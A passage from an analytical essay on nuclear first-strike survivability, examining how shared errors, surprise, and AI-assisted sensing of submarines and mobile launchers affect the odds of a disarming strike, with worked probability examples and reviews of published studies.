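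Warheads aimed at one point scatter around it. This random error differs from one warhead to the next, so over 2,000 warheads the good and bad luck nearly cancel out. The centre of the scatter may also be off target, which is a systematic error called bias. If a map places a whole silo field 20 metres south of its true position, every warhead aimed at that field will tend to land 20 metres too far south. Errors in the attacker's model of gravity, or unexpected winds over the target, can have the same effect.

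Bunn and Tsipis compared random errors to 2,000 rolls of a die, whose average is easy to predict. An error common to the whole force is like a single roll, and their results depend heavily on that error.

| Share of silos destroyed by two warheads each | No bias | Bias of about 280 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% | 63% |
| A quarter of missiles fail | 72% | 50% |
| Explosions also disrupt later warheads slightly | 65% | 45% |
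| Other estimates also prove too favourable | 45% | 31% |

The last row involves shared errors too. If silos are harder or warheads weaker than the attacker thinks, the error affects the whole attack. Bunn and Tsipis noted that nobody had ever tested a silo against a nuclear explosion, and that most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000. They concluded that a planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the silos.

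If the whole attack in the second row has a one-in-five chance of a shared bias of 280 metres, the expected number of silos destroyed is 0.8 × 720 + 0.2 × 500 = 676. The chance of destroying fewer than 600 is then one in five, whereas it would be less than one in a million if each silo had an independent 67.6% chance of destruction.

A bias may affect only part of the force. If the silos were in six equal fields, each with its own independent one-in-five chance of the same bias, the attacker would destroy fewer than 600 silos about 3.6% of the time. The attacker's odds therefore depend on how widely errors are shared, as well as on whether they are shared at all.

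Five years earlier, the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) had allowed for such doubts. It projected that a more accurate Soviet force could destroy over 90% of American land-based missiles by the mid-to-late 1980s, leaving about 100, but it gave a 5% chance that 250 would survive. If 1,000 silos each had an independent 10% chance of surviving, there would be only a 5% chance that more than about 116 would survive. The report's much wider range makes sense only if some of the uncertainty applied to many missiles at once.

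A more recent simulation by Montoya and Kemp has a narrower margin. Their article in War on the Rocks, *Launch Under Attack*, modelled Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles, running each attack 10,000 times. With one warhead per silo, 205 missiles survived, and when Russia used all its deployed ballistic missiles, 102 survived, both give or take nine. That margin is no wider than independent chance at each silo would produce, so it evidently leaves out uncertainty about the accuracy of the Russian force as a whole. Montoya and Kemp favoured Russia by assuming no launch failures, duds, navigation errors or interference between warheads. Including those problems could only have raised the number of survivors, but a wrong estimate of Russian accuracy or silo strength could raise or lower it.

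As with the five submarines, shared uncertainty can also help an attacker who needs to destroy everything. In the example with 800 targets, suppose every warhead has the same probability of success, and the attacker thinks 0.7 and 0.8 are equally likely. Using the average, 0.75, gives a 4.4% chance that no target survives. Calculating the chance for each case and then averaging gives 14%, almost all of it from the 0.8 case.

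The effect of an aiming error depends on how close a warhead must land to destroy its target. A bias of 280 metres matters a great deal against a silo, but it would hardly matter against an air base or a garrison of unarmoured launchers, which a nuclear weapon can wreck from much farther away. Aiming bias can therefore cause many strikes on silos to fail together, but it only weakly correlates failures across legs. A fault in a type of missile that the attacker uses against silos, ports and airfields would correlate those failures much more strongly.

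Podvig's later evidence on Soviet accuracy shows how large a shared error can be. American intelligence estimated a typical miss of 250 metres, and Bunn and Tsipis allowed for it to be 10% worse. Podvig's figure of about 400 metres is 60% worse. At that accuracy, with a quarter of missiles failing and no bias, two warheads per silo would destroy about 43% of silos instead of 72%. This is slightly fewer than in Bunn and Tsipis's case where every estimate proved too favourable. However, the error was American, and Soviet planners had their own test records, though they presumably knew less about the strength of American silos.

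### Wu's model of China

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, used a simplified exchange model to test whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet attack in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. Wu broadly agreed with Lieber and Press that China's force was vulnerable, but unlike them, he concluded that China needs very little for effective deterrence.

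Surprise mattered less against China than against Russia. Tom Sauer, another critic in Lantis and colleagues, put the Chinese arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, of which only 30 could reach another continent. Lieber and Press argued that putting such a small force on alert would do little to protect it. They also doubted that China's first modern mobile missile would help, because it could reach the continental United States only from a small area north of Korea, where American forces could concentrate their search. Early Soviet missile submarines had the same problem. Only a longer-range version of the missile would let China's launchers use more of the country.

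If a force is vulnerable whether or not it has warning, the attacker's success depends less on surprise and more on intelligence. Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* centers on "first strike uncertainty", which means denying a potential attacker confidence that a disarming strike would succeed completely. The uncertainty must be high enough to deter, but the defender need not be sure that any weapon would survive.

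Doubts that apply to the whole force are especially useful for deterrence. Suppose an attacker knows of 20 Chinese missiles and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance that at least one survives is 18%. If the attacker uses more warheads and raises its chance against each missile to 99.9%, that risk falls to 2%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that China has hidden missiles that the attacker doesn't know about. The risk of retaliation is then 26% with the original attack and 12% with the larger one, because extra warheads aimed at known missiles don't reduce the chance that others are hidden.

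Lieber and Press differed most from their critics on whether a 12% risk would deter anyone. Sauer thought one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon was enough to deter an attack. Wirtz thought even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders. Lieber and Press replied that Germany, Britain and Russia all took enormous risks in 1914, and that Japan attacked a much stronger United States in 1941. They also cited American plans from the 1950s, which called for a massive nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, although leaders were never certain that the Soviet Union could not retaliate. According to Lieber and Press, the plans changed only when those leaders expected that enough Soviet weapons would survive an attack to destroy several American cities.

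These cases show that leaders gamble, but they are weaker evidence that a leader would accept the foreseeable loss of a city as a result of choosing to strike first. The governments that went to war in 1914 did not know how many people they would lose. The American plan of the 1950s, which no president had to carry out, was a response to an expected invasion.

Wu's latest case is 16 years old. China now has 620 warheads and many more mobile launchers than it had then, so his results describe a force that no longer exists. His idea of first strike uncertainty could still apply, since a larger arsenal gives an attacker more targets to find and more chances to miss one.

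### Adding up the survivors

For *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (2019), Luisa Rodriguez of the research group Rethink Priorities read the published work on each leg and judged what share would survive, rather than building one model of an attack. The table gives her ranges for a Russian force that does not launch on warning. Where she gave losses, the table converts them to survivors.

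| Russian weapons | Share surviving | Warheads surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 10–100% | 40–430 |
| Bombers | 60–100% | 280–470 |
| Silo missiles | 1–25% | about 5–110 |
| Mobile missiles | 50–90% | about 120–215 |
| Total | | 450–1,240 |

The range for submarines is very wide because Russia had sometimes kept few of them at sea. Rodriguez quoted an estimate that nine submarines made only five patrols between them in 2012. She expected nearly all American submarines to survive, and put the American total at 990 to 1,500 warheads. (The low figure is less than the sum of her low estimates for each leg, about 1,180, which suggests that she allowed for some further loss.)

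The low and high ends of her Russian total are, to within rounding, the sums of the low and high figures for the separate legs. Adding the ranges this way gives the results if all the legs do badly together or all do well together, as they would if one cause decided every leg. If the legs were independent, four bad results would seldom coincide, and the total would be easier to predict. Combining the ranges as independent errors, with each equally likely to contain the true value, gives roughly 615 to 1,075. Choosing between the two ranges requires a judgment about how strongly the legs' results are correlated, which the estimates for the separate legs can't provide.

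Rodriguez's figures differ so much from those of Lieber and Press partly because the two analyses assume different amounts of warning. She expected most bombers to take off in time, whereas in the 2006 model they were caught on the ground. If a surprise attack caught Russia's bombers, it would probably also catch more of its submarines in port and more of its launchers in garrison, so 450 could be too high.

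She also listed possibilities outside her ranges, including a secret method of tracking submarines and a cyber attack alongside the strike. Even the low end of her range leaves Russia with hundreds of warheads, so whatever chance a disarming strike has of succeeding lies almost entirely in these speculative cases, though it is reasonable to set them aside for most other purposes. Lieber and Press had argued in 2017 that better sensors were making some of them more plausible.

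One of Rodriguez's sources, a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, contains a smaller example of dependence. The study calculated that 720 American warheads, two for each of Russia's 360 silos, would severely damage all but 24 silos. A third warhead for each silo would damage only seven more, leaving 17. If the third warhead had the same independent chance of damaging its silo as the first two, only about six would remain. This is probably because the silos that survive two warheads are mostly the hardest ones, so their survival is a sign that the third will fail too.

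### From a model's result to the odds of a strike

A model that assumes surprise can still help estimate the odds that all the legs fall, if the forecaster also estimates the chance of surprise. Suppose an attacker achieves surprise with probability 0.3. Each of the three legs falls with probability 0.9 with surprise and 0.1 without it, and in both cases each leg's fate is independent of the others'.

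| Method | Odds of disarming the victim |
|---|---|
| Assume surprise, as a model might | 73% |
| Work out both cases, then average | 22% |
| Find the overall odds for each leg, then multiply | 4% |

Quoting the model's result as the strike's overall odds of success overstates those odds more than threefold. Multiplying together the overall odds for the legs, 0.34 each, understates them more than fivefold, for the same reason as in the earlier common-cause model.

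The 0.3 has to come from judgements made outside the model about intelligence, early warning and politics. If Wirtz is right that surprise is least likely when a government most wants to attack, the value must also vary with the circumstances.

Because the assumptions favour the attacker, a failed strike in a model is stronger evidence than a successful one. Montoya and Kemp assumed that Russian missiles never malfunctioned and still found that about 100 American silo missiles would survive. Unless their figures for accuracy or silo strength are badly wrong, more would survive a real attack. Lieber and Press assumed complete surprise and found that a United States strike had a reasonable chance of success, but a real attack could fail because one submarine had already left port.

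## AI-assisted detection of submarines and mobile launchers

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that computers were undermining the two main ways of protecting a nuclear arsenal. Precise guidance had made hardened silos much easier to destroy, and better remote sensing was making concealment harder. Sensors worked from more kinds of platform, collected more kinds of signal, watched continuously for longer, produced sharper images and transmitted data much faster. Each of these trends affects more than one leg, so the argument implies that submarines and mobile launchers will become easier to find at the same time.

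AI seems to strengthen this argument because software can search far more data than human analysts can, though it doesn't help equally with every step of finding a weapon. If one system exposed every hidden weapon, the chance of success against all the legs could approach the chance of success against the hardest one.

### Four steps in a search

The searcher has to collect a signal from the weapon, process the data to separate the signal from noise, identify the source as a real target, and track it until an attack arrives. AI helps most with processing and identifying, and much of that help applies to both legs because the same chips and software training methods can be used to search for mobile launchers and submarines.

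It is harder to use the same sensors for both submarines and mobile launchers. Light and radar travel easily through air, but seawater blocks radar almost at once and light within a few hundred metres. A satellite that can photograph a mobile launcher therefore receives almost no signal from a submarine at depth, and software cannot recover what the sensor did not receive.

Suppose an attacker's sensors pick up a usable signal from the launchers with probability 0.8 and from the submarines with probability 0.1, independently. AI has an even chance of working as well as the attacker hopes. If it does, software turns a signal into a reliable location with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5. On average the attacker locates the launchers with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the submarines with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and multiplying those gives 0.039. Working out each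 case first and then averaging gives

0.8 × 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.042

The shared software correlates success against the two legs, but it raises the probability of joint success by only about 8%. Even perfect software could not raise that probability above 0.08, because the attacker rarely has a submarine signal to process. In the first common-cause model, the correction for correlation was thirtyfold because the shared capability raised the probability of success against every leg from 0.05 to 0.9.

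The example assumes that submarine signals are scarce. But Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert at the Royal United Services Institute, argued in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough high-quality sensors and struggle to sort through more and messier data than people can manage. If he is right, existing recordings contain many submarine signals that nobody has noticed, and the example's figure of 0.1 is too low. Much of the disagreement about AI and submarines is about how much of a quiet submarine's sound reaches a microphone.

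### What sensors can collect from a submarine

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined four technologies that some analysts expect to expose submarines: quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that only applying AI to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, offered a real improvement in detection. Sanchez considered that improvement incremental and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

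*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) makes a similar forecast for the next 20 years and beyond, and explains the physics behind it. Tom Stefanick is a Brookings fellow who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985.

Quantum sensors could measure the small distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Existing instruments detect it at about 1 kilometre, and some advocates claim that quantum sensors could do so at 6 kilometres. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, a sensor would have to be 216 times as sensitive to reach that range. Each sensor would then cover about 113 square kilometres, so watching 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take nearly 90,000 of them. Stefanick writes that a magnetic decoy would very easily fool a more sensitive instrument.

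A laser on a satellite could in principle detect a submarine's hull through clear water. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge et al., 2020) reports that a Chinese programme aims to find submarines this way at depths of up to 500 metres. By Stefanick's rough calculation, the satellite would have to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second, and any object 10 metres across would produce a false contact. Cloud covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait and would repeatedly interrupt tracking there.

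Radar works through cloud and can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine makes at the surface. Both superpowers have studied this since the 1970s. But the disturbance is much harder to detect in strong wind, or when a submarine moves slowly at depth, as missile submarines do on patrol.

Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes, works even against a very quiet submarine. But the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulses from far beyond the sonar's detection range, which gives them time to avoid it.

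The range of passive sonar varies widely. Chinese naval researchers estimated that a large American seabed array would detect a slow Chinese submarine near the Miyako Strait at 5 to 63 kilometres, depending on the conditions and the method. The strait, one of the main exits from China's coastal waters to the Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that climate change was shrinking acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

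AI can detect a fainter signal in the same recording, and Sanchez's incremental gain comes from this kind of processing. But more sensitive detection software flags more noise as well as catching more submarines. A search over a large sea involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in a million still produces 24 false contacts a day.

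False contacts cause lasting errors because tracking software links them into plausible paths that no submarine took. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Better AI can move that threshold only by improving the contacts fed into the tracker.

The software also needs examples to learn from. A navy can record its own coastal waters continuously, and it knows where its own submarines were at the time. An attacker has far fewer recordings of a foreign missile submarine, and those come from waters it seldom visits. Stefanick therefore expects AI to help the navy protecting the submarines at least as much as the navy hunting them. China is already buying the necessary equipment. In testimony to a congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) described underwater drones and sensors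 as ways for China to offset the long-standing American advantage at sea.

The Defense Department reviewed Stefanick's article before release, so the article would not describe a secret American method of tracking submarines if one existed. Outsiders underestimated such methods during the Cold War. A secret sensor would still face the same physical limits underwater as a publicly known one.

### From one detection to a complete picture

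In Stefanick's worked example, the hunter has nearly every advantage. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each missile submarine patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans know the boundaries. The attack submarines detect any missile submarine within 10 kilometres, never get a false alarm and meet no resistance.

If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, they can enter water that the Americans have already searched. After 60 days, the Americans would have only about a 10% chance of having found all five submarines. After 180 days, they would have a 77% chance of having found all five and a 95% chance of having found any given one.

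If AI doubles the detection range, the same method gives a nearly 50% chance of finding all five boats within 60 days, up from about 10%. That increase would matter a great deal in a long conventional war, but a disarming strike needs all five positions at the same moment. The chance of finding every boat in a single day rises only from about one in a billion to about one in 30 million.

The hunters could instead follow each boat as they find it, or wait outside its port and follow it from there. The US Navy worked this way in the 1970s, and Stefanick considers it the most plausible approach today. But it occupies a large share of the about 50 American attack submarines for months, in waters where the other side can lay mines and sensors and lead a pursuer past them. James Fanell, a retired Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough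 to find with high certainty once a crisis had begun.

Communication is the obstacle to using large numbers of underwater drones to make up for the shortage of submarines. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Bruce Jones and David Victor, accepts that the AI revolution is real but holds that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, the report argues that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks in which AI links many devices, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with an underwater drone.

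Drones lack the endurance to follow a nuclear submarine for a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over to another nearby. Stefanick estimated that if a drone could signal over 10 kilometres, a generous assumption for a drone trying to stay hidden, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones on station at once, and more in transit and repair. The number falls with the square of the signalling range, so at 20 kilometres it would be 25,000. Smarter drones would not reduce the number much, because the limit is how far the signal carries.

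The same limit weakens sensor fusion. In the simpler form, each sensor processes its own data and sends a short report of whether it detected anything. In the more powerful form, all the sensors send their raw data to one computer, which can find a weak signal that no single sensor would have reported. AI should help most with the second form, but that form also needs the most communication. A satellite can send its raw data home by radio, but a drone deep underwater cannot. Seabed cables can carry raw data near friendly shores, which again favours the defender.

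### Mobile launchers

Searchers can collect far more data on land than at sea. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) argues that advanced technology is making the United States and others increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. The claim that AI will expose hidden weapons is most credible for mobile missiles, because satellites can already image any truck in the open and software can sort the images.

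Searching becomes more difficult when it has to be continuous. Ordinary cameras can't see in the dark or through cloud. Radar can, but space-based radar has three modes, each with its own limits, according to a research proposal from the Stanton Foundation (2021). One mode detects only moving targets, so it loses a launcher that parks. Another covers only a small area at a time. The proposal argues that some estimates exaggerate what the sensors can do because they ignore such limits.

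Gaps in coverage make a mobile launcher harder to find because the area it could be in grows quickly. A launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes and within 30 kilometres after an hour. The second area is 36 times as large, although roads and terrain would rule out much of it.

In 2021, Thomas MacDonald modelled the use of radar satellites to track and target mobile missile launchers. His model tracked how the searcher's uncertainty about each launcher's position grew, calculated how an attacker would use warheads to cover the area where the launcher might be, and used real nuclear forces to represent both a peer and a weaker adversary. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found the system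 vulnerable to several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and thought it unlikely to meaningfully threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

The cost estimate may become outdated. Stefanick notes that commercial constellations of imaging satellites are growing rapidly, and 50 satellites is no longer an implausible number. MacDonald's argument about countermeasures is stronger, because a larger constellation does not help much in finding a launcher in a tunnel.

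Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, had reached a similar view of the DF-31, China's first modern long-range mobile missile. Li argued that relatively simple countermeasures could defeat continuous tracking by a radar system the United States was then proposing, but did not think the missiles' survival was guaranteed, given the huge size of the American arsenal. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for some uncertainty about a launcher's location by striking a wider area. This is far less useful against a submarine, which can be anywhere in a much larger space.

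Chinese military researchers are now more worried than Li was. The studies in the New York Times review warn of faster American strikes as well as easier detection. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, quoted by Stanciuc, wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

A faster decision would help an attacker against any moving target, so it links success across the legs. The effect is limited because the missile's flight time stays the same. If the flight takes 30 minutes and the decision time falls from 15 minutes to 90 seconds, the total delay falls from 45 minutes to 31.5, and the area where a launcher could be shrinks by about half. This is useful to the attacker, but a launcher crew could cancel the gain by driving somewhat faster.

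The Chinese studies are better evidence of what Beijing fears than of what the United States can do, because military researchers have reason to plan for the worst case and have no access to the American systems. Still, the fear seems widespread. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst who studies China's nuclear strategy, told The New York Times that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive. China has been spreading its weapons across different kinds of hiding places and shelters. It has added about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and it tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Spreading weapons out would be a poor response if Beijing thought one AI system could find them all, so the government presumably expects at least some of the hiding places to remain undetected.

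### The case that the oceans will become transparent

The most developed argument against Sanchez and Stefanick comes from the Australian National University. Bradbury and colleagues, mostly scientists and engineers, judged it likely, with a probability of 80%, that science and technology would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors could detect large foreign objects such as submarines in the water.

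They imagined a dense network of sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships, underwater drones and the seabed. Besides sound, the sensors would detect magnetic, chemical and biological traces and even particles from the submarine's reactor, and computers would compare these readings with a detailed model of the ocean. They expected progress in hiding submarines to continue, but this lowered the probability that the oceans would become transparent only from 88% to 80%. Without the West's geographical advantages, the probability was 71%, or 83% if there was also no progress in hiding submarines.

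The group's main insight is that a submarine built to be quiet may still leave other detectable traces. A defender would have to suppress every trace, because a searcher needs only one that works. Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends around 2045, so the periods the two studies cover overlap less than they seem to.

The probabilities deserve little weight. They come from a program that combines expert judgements, nearly all of which the experts entered as either 75% or 90%. They generally gave 90% to fields that had advanced quickly and 75% to those that had advanced steadily. The evidence came from 16 publications. One, a 2015 report by the naval analyst Bryan Clark, supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues in the model, so an error in Clark's outlook would push most of the inputs in the same direction. A paper on finding sharks from DNA in seawater counted as strong evidence that new sensors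 would be able to detect the next generation of stealthy submarines.

The mesh also needs good batteries, underwater communication, autonomous vehicles, sensors and a state able to make them all work together. In the Australian model, progress in one area makes progress in the next more likely, but no single area is indispensable. If all five were instead necessary, and each independently had an 80% chance, the chance of getting the whole mesh would be 33%. It would be higher if the advances tended to occur together, as they might, because the model treats computing as a driver of both autonomous vehicles and sensors, but it could not exceed 80%. Even a complete mesh would still have to track every submarine continuously before an attacker could disarm the fleet.

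Quadir writes in an article from City St George's, University of London, that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are already eroding the protection submarines had when detection relied on sound. The 5% figure in Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* comes from a Chinese defence-industry study.

Taken at face value, a 5% chance of escape for each boat means an attacker would sink all five submarines on alert 77% of the time if the outcomes are independent, and 95% of the time if a single method either works against all of them or fails against all of them. The chance of escape also depends on where the hunt starts. An attacker could have a 95% chance of sinking a boat whose location is already narrowed down to a small patch of sea, yet almost no chance of finding it in the open ocean.

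### Deception and the fused picture

AI can also help hide weapons. In 2019, RAND researchers Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggested that military deception might prove to be AI's "killer app". According to Stefanick, they reasoned that generative AI is very good at making fake data of any kind. In a search for nuclear weapons, this could include false radio messages or the sound of a submarine that isn't there.

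Stefanick thinks AI will improve submarine detection only modestly, because simple decoys already work. A navy can record one of its own submarines and play the sound on a loop through an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water, the high frequencies that might reveal the fake fade with distance. Russia has advertised a large underwater drone, the Surrogat, as able to imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres, but its actual performance is unknown.

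On land, a defender can build dummy launchers and use AI to help surround them with believable radio traffic and movements. If each of China's 132 intercontinental missile launchers had three convincing decoys, an attacker would face 528 targets. Chinese researchers are also studying ways to insert false objects into satellite radar images, although this requires precise knowledge of the satellite's position.

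Attackers will use AI to spot decoys, and nobody can say in general which side gains more. The defender has the advantage of knowing which weapons are real, so it can test its decoys against its own detection software. The attacker may never learn whether its software can tell decoys from real weapons.

Deception affects the joint odds differently depending on how the attacker combines its sensors. Suppose an attacker finds each leg with probability 0.9 when its information about that leg is accurate, and the defender has a trick to protect each leg that works with probability 0.2. The tricks succeed or fail independently.

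| How the attacker combines its data | Attacker finds both legs | Defender deceives it about both |
|---|---|---|
| A separate picture of each leg | 52% | 4% |
| One picture, which either trick corrupts | 52% | 36% |
| One picture, which only both tricks together corrupt | 78% | 4% |

Fusion helps the attacker only in the last row, where one sensor can expose a deception that works on another. This is realistic within a leg, since a dummy truck that fools a camera may look wrong on radar or send no radio messages. It is much less realistic between legs, because a seabed microphone cannot help identify a dummy truck.

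The middle row could arise if one AI system interprets the data for both legs and a defender learns how to mislead it. The attacker is as likely to find both legs as with separate pictures, but nine times as likely to be wrong about both at once. It would also have little sign of the error, because the false picture would look complete. Sharing a system can therefore make both searches succeed or fail together, as with the single method against five submarines, and this gives the defender a reason to look for the system's weakness. A careful attacker might keep the two searches separate, even though this gives up some of the correlation that would help it.

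### Which steps the two legs share

| Step | Submarines at sea | Mobile launchers | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting a signal | Mostly sound, over kilometres or tens of kilometres | Light, radar and radio, from satellites and aircraft | Little apart from intercepted messages |
| Processing it | Sonar software | Image and radio software | Chips, methods and researchers |
| Identifying the target | Recordings of submarines | Images of vehicles | Methods, but not training data |
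| Keeping track | Attack submarines and seabed sensors | Many satellites and aircraft | Computers ashore and faster decisions |

Progress against the two legs should be positively correlated because the middle steps have so much in common. A forecaster who learned that American software had become much better at picking launchers out of satellite images could reasonably expect a small improvement in sonar too. The improvement should be small because the hardest parts of finding a submarine are collecting the signal and maintaining the track, and satellites contribute little to either.

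The correlation is much stronger for weapons that haven't left their bases. Satellites can photograph a submarine in port as easily as a launcher in its garrison or a bomber on a runway, and Stefanick assumes that rivals can detect any missile submarine in port or on the surface. With software that compared images of every base each day, an attacker could learn when an unusually large share of all three legs was at base. This would help with the kind of surprise attack Lieber and Press modelled in 2006, and it needs no breakthrough in sensing. The attacker would also learn how many submarines were away from port, but not where they were.

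Sending more weapons out during a crisis therefore protects each leg and also makes success against one leg less correlated with success against the others. The weapons move from places that one set of satellites can watch to places that require different sensors. AI would have to provide a new way to collect a signal from submarines on patrol, perhaps through physics that nobody has yet thought to use, before better processing could put them at the same risk as launchers.

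## Scenarios in which a lead in AI defeats every leg

Submarines at sea and mobile launchers give off such different signals that better sensing software would only weakly link success against one to success against the other. A large general lead in AI might make that link much stronger. A state with the equivalent of millions of extra scientists and engineers could improve its sonar, satellites, missiles and hacking at the same time, and its progress against every leg would then have the same cause.

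In *AI and International Security*, written for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier models have usually improved at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, they argue, the group that first reaches one threshold of capability will be the first to reach many. In their example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so a century of advances would arrive within a decade, before the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment.

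Even if AI improves a country's ability to develop weapons against every leg at once, those weapons might not be ready at the same time. Each one also needs tests, factories and money, and the rival can respond in the meantime. The published arguments differ mainly on how far a very capable AI would remove these obstacles.

### Six requirements and one price

Govind Pimpale, whose blog essay cited the 2006 model of an attack on Russia, makes the fullest case for a single cause in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must achieve simultaneously, and argues that deterrence has held because they cost too much, not because they are physically impossible. If AI made military research and production cheap, all six would become easier together. The last column of the table adds conditions that cheap research alone would not meet.

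| Requirement | What a lead in AI might supply | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Faster missiles, and hacking that confuses the warning system | Getting the weapons into position unnoticed |
| Destroy the submarines | Radar and laser satellites, and better underwater drones | A signal strong enough to detect |
| Destroy the mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Launchers in view or still in garrison |
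| Destroy the silos | More accurate missiles | Enough warheads, arriving in time |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit | Years of construction, and the rival's decoys |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Small, accurate warheads that cause little fallout | A leader willing to start a nuclear war |

The radar satellites are the most direct link between two legs, since Pimpale expects one constellation to find both launchers and the wakes of submarines. They are also a weak point in the argument, because a slow, deep submarine barely disturbs the surface. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to track them.

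Most of the case therefore depends on cost. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies to show how much of the aerospace business is office work that AI could do. Research takes 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%, which leaves 31–51% for making and launching the product. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale argues that engineering also accounts for most of the price of many components. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. This is plausible for specialised parts made in small numbers, but less so for metal and fuel.

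Even if AI made interceptors ten times cheaper, defence might still cost more than attack. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building interceptors can't keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse, but that would take a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal, and a defence needs many more interceptors than there are missiles to stop.

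In the longer blog essay, Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to break out after its AI lead became large enough. Pimpale also concedes that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up the work once people could not run experiments fast enough. The programmes share researchers in this scenario, but a sea trial, a satellite launch and an interceptor test each need their own equipment and have their own delays. If three programmes each had an independent 50% chance of finishing within three years, the chance of all three being ready by then would be one in eight.

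### Multiplying the steps

A sceptic might give each of Pimpale's six requirements a 50% chance and multiply them to get a 1.6% chance of meeting all six. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver used the same method to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, and so a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

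Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast to illustrate three mistakes. The most important is multiplying the wrong probabilities. The probability of passing each stage should be conditional on passing every earlier one, and a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. People also overlook other routes to the outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Arbital's version of the argument, *Multiple stage fallacy*, adds that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a fight at the convention, unnecessary.

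A forecast about a disarming strike can go wrong in all these ways. It helps to begin with the hardest requirement. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of becoming able to destroy a rival's submarines. A state that managed this would probably have transformed its sensing and engineering, so a forecaster might then give it an 80% chance against mobile launchers and 90% for each of the three other technical requirements. The chance of meeting all five is

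0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.058

A forecaster who ignored what success against submarines implies about the other targets, and assigned a 30% chance of success against the launchers and 50% against each of the other three, would put the chance of defeating every leg at less than 0.4%.

The sixth requirement, a leader's willingness to start a nuclear war, differs from the others because being able to find submarines does little to increase it. If the probability of that willingness is 0.2 however capable the AI is, multiplying by 0.2 lowers the chance that a strike both happens and works to about 1.2%.

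Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) makes the general version of this point in reply to Yudkowsky, who had ridiculed his estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could one day be revived. Kaufman explained that he had already made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. Under those conditions, multiplying the probabilities is correct. Businesses routinely do this to estimate what share of potential customers will get through each step to a purchase. Kaufman granted that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. The comparison with business also makes the method look more reliable than it is for disarming strikes, because a company can count how many people pass each step, and nobody has comparable data on strikes.

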